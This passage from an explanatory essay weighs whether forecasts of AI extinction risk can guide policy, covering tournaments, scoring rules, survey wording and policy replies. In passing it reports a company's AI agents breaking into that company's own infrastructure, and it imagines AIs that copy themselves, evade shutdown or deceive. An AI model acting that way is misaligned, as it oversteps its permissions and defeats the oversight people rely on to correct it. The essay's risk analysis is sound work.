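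The result depends on how surprising the pauses were. Someone who thought an unresponsive world had only a 50% chance of reacting quickly would update more, raising the probability of a responsive world to 57% and lowering the total risk to 27%. So part of the disagreement is about whether even a reckless company would have paused after its own agents broke into its infrastructure. I'd guess most would have, at least for a few days, so the length and cost of OpenAI's pauses are better evidence than the fact that it paused.

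More telling evidence is due soon. The companies' first deadlines under the accord are 31 December and 31 January, and the Super Intelligence Force should report around the start of February, shortly after the new Congress meets. Companies can easily hire an auditor, but they will face a harder test when an auditor finds a serious problem in a model that is ready for sale while a competitor's is already on the market.

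## Whether the numbers are reliable enough to guide policy

A government that goes beyond talks and voluntary commitments has to justify its policies to the people they burden. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of extinction risk can't provide that justification. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a number that nobody can explain to those who lose out, such as users of AI models that anyone can download.

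They republished the essay in 2026 and wrote that newer estimates are no more rigorous. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI.

### No comparable cases and no tested theory

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because it has records of many similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of similar cases a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different reference class might change the insurer's estimate by only 20% or so.

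To estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The choice of precedent can matter a lot, since the two sides in the 2023 debate relied on different ones and ended with very different estimates.

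Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help much in estimating the risk of extinction. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that these deaths, unlike deaths from terrorism, are too few to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny risk, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

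A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes can be that precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and he is unsure only about which bust contains it.

Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

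AI has no theory comparable to the one behind the asteroid calculation. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much shakier than the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address loss of control. Carlsmith divides his argument into six premises, which makes it easier to examine, but he still relies on his own judgement for the probability of each premise.

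Judgements vary widely even among people who have studied the subject for months. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found only the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

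### Why rare events are hard to score

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good record on other subjects is little reason to trust her estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. People can reasonably trust a forecaster who can't explain her numbers if she is usually right about similar questions. But if someone with a fine record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe her, because elections have so little to do with aliens.

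They also argue that a track record can't reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their scores under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

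The numbers are so large because G is wrong only about very unlikely events. If her minimum is ε, and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she is wrong about a fraction ε of events. F's average advantage per forecast is then roughly ε² with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and ε³ with the Brier score, which uses the squared error. Luck in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts N, so

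N ≈ 1/ε⁴ (logarithmic score) or N ≈ 1/ε⁶ (Brier score)

With ε = 0.01, these come to 10⁸ and 10¹².

The thought experiment exaggerates the difficulty because F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the rare ones. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough with the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every event on the list had a true probability below 1%.

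Researchers could test forecasters on a long list of small risks whose probabilities are known. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, suggested asking about deaths from lightning or falling fridges, where statistics give the answer (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Such a test could identify people who routinely exaggerate small risks, but it couldn't show that their estimates for AI are too high, since they may have good reasons to think AI is more dangerous.

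The tournament's organisers also rewarded participants for closely predicting what superforecasters and experts would say, to avoid waiting until 2100 for a result. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people rewarded for matching superforecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the actual outcome, and both groups did better than people with no reward.

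But researchers could check the answers to those questions soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that on extinction, where there is little evidence to find, participants may do best by repeating the last published median. The estimates would then converge without becoming more accurate.

### What three years of results show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published an accuracy check, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened in AI, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

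| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. In all these examples, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

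The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in either group didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

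The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and every correlation was close to zero. So the results give no reason to trust worried participants more or less than unworried ones about extinction.

Karger had expected an unclear result, because people who disagreed about the long run had made fairly similar short-run forecasts. AI progress can look the same for a few years whether it is about to level off or speed up dramatically.

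The results are more informative about timelines. They suggest that forecasts made in 2022 put advanced AI too late, and that the superforecasters' dates were further off than the experts'. The four AI results are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because the same improvements in language models produced most of them. They also don't show that newer forecasts are too late, since forecasters have seen these results and moved their dates earlier.

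The sceptics in the 2023 debate already thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, so correcting their dates alone wouldn't raise their risk estimates to the level of the worried experts'. But some sceptics gave low estimates because they expected AI to take centuries to become dominant, and they have reason to reconsider that expectation because they have been wrong about the speed of AI progress so far.

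The forecasts face a harder test in 2030. In one tournament question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Even if he clearly says it does, that wouldn't settle how dangerous AGI is.

### How the question changes the answer

The institute also asked 912 college graduates how likely extinction was by 2100, and they answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same group saw ten examples of known probabilities and then answered in the form "1 in X".

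| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The estimated chance that AI causes extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. With about 8 billion people alive, that lowers the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270, and a government would treat those two risks very differently.

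The follow-up both changed the format and added examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The examples ranged from a coin toss to the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and both medians were just below that last figure. When the researchers later removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction is extremely unlikely. The percentages could be just as arbitrary, since people rarely use percentages for risks far below 1%.

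Comparison with a known risk can also improve an estimate. When Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. He told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. But she knew how stings compare with lightning, and nobody has similar knowledge about the risk of human extinction from AI.

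As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the "1 in X" format on superforecasters or experts. They should be less easily swayed, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and most of the experts had already thought about the risk. AI researchers aren't immune to wording, though. Asking for a year instead of a probability changed their answers to every prediction question in the 2016 survey, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

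Surveys of the public give different estimates even when they all use percentages. In a Rethink Priorities survey (2024), Americans gave a median probability of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 70% among audience members surveyed after a Harvard discussion of Soares's book. They had chosen to attend and had just heard the case for alarm. The question also covered severe disempowerment and asked about "unimpeded" AI development, so respondents may have left out any response by society.

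The format of a probability also affects how readers react to it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than 5%, and "5 in 100" more alarming still. It suggests giving the same figure in more than one format, which would help people understand an estimate but not judge whether it is right.

### Whether an accurate number would help

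The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, raises a different objection, that even a correct forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. He retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company hadn't asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a minister who knew the risk was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to inspect data centres, fund alignment research or stockpile protective equipment.

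Harford also thinks people often make predictions as small talk or to get attention, and that worry about AI can distract them from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The second point is a reason to compare risks carefully, which is hard without some estimate of the size of each.

He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller disasters. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, uses AI systems to forecast losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and those losses may be evidence about larger ones. The systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. But titotal's point about past deaths applies here too, because a good record on accidents with today's AI wouldn't show that the same systems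 can judge the risk from a deceptive superintelligence.

### Which replies answer which objection

Karger's main reply is that policymakers already rely on forecasts of these risks, usually without saying so. Suppose a safety law would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Even if extinction counted as a loss of only $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the law would be worth its cost if the risk were above 0.1%. A government that rejects the law because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%.

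This argument answers people who think ignoring the estimates is neutral, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. It also doesn't meet the demand for justification, since people burdened by the law can still ask why they should believe the risk is above 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that are worthwhile across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one. But they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it, and a policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

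Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against requiring companies to report incidents, which costs them little. People who might die in a catastrophe also deserve a justification for being exposed to that risk.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers the objection about reference classes. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, points out that nuclear escalation has no good reference class either, because only one war has involved nuclear weapons. On 15 December 2021, with 100 people forecasting, Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. The forecast rose to 45% by 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same weeks, *Foreign Policy* and Al Jazeera published articles predicting that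 it wouldn't.

So a number can be useful even when analysts disagree about which past cases are relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, and largely agree with Scott Alexander's defense of giving probabilities to one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. They object that the estimates for human extinction from AI are unreliable in practice. The Ukraine example doesn't refute this, because countries had invaded each other many times before and the forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border.

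Hickman also argues that numbers reveal disagreements that words hide. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of doom at about 15%. To them, this shows that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But her estimate also showed how unusual her optimism was, which the word "optimist" alone would not have done.

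Stating beliefs as numbers also lets other people check whether they are consistent. In Hickman's example, someone puts the extinction risk at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if one happened. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk already makes one in 100,000, ten times the stated total. If that person had said only that they were "not very worried" but "would worry more after an attack", nobody could have found the mistake.

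When estimates are unreliable, Karger advises testing whether a decision stays the same at 0.3% and at 3%, roughly the superforecasters' and experts' medians. The $10 billion law is worth its cost at both figures, so a government needn't decide which group to believe. If the law cost $100 billion, it would be worth its cost only if the risk were above 1%, and the government would have to decide. Neither version is worth its cost at a risk of 1 in 30 million, so the test works only if the true risk is near the range tested.

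Conditional estimates are the best reply to Harford's objection, because they compare things a government could do. The comparison can also be right despite some errors that would make an estimate of the overall risk useless. If a forecaster's estimates are all three times too high, and she reports a 30% risk under one policy and 15% under another, she is still right that the second policy halves the risk. But she overstates the benefit in percentage points, which matters if the policy is expensive. She also may not exaggerate both risks equally, since both estimates are judgements with no tested theory behind them.

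A conditional estimate also needs two situations that people can describe. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this is easy for asteroids, because people can ask what would happen if nobody tried to deflect an asteroid. For AI, a world with no safety effort at all is hard to define, as Christiano also found. Forecasters can avoid this problem by comparing two specific policies, such as a licensing law and voluntary testing.

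A government can also tie a policy to an observable event. It could decide now that if independent testers find that an AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, companies must stop training more capable systems until they fix the problem. To choose that rule, the government needs to judge how dangerous such an AI would be, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely humanity is to go extinct this century.

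Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones as long as the milestone reflects ability outside the test. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that AI will match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this by scores on graduate exams. They think these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in the world. A rule that depended on them could therefore stop harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.
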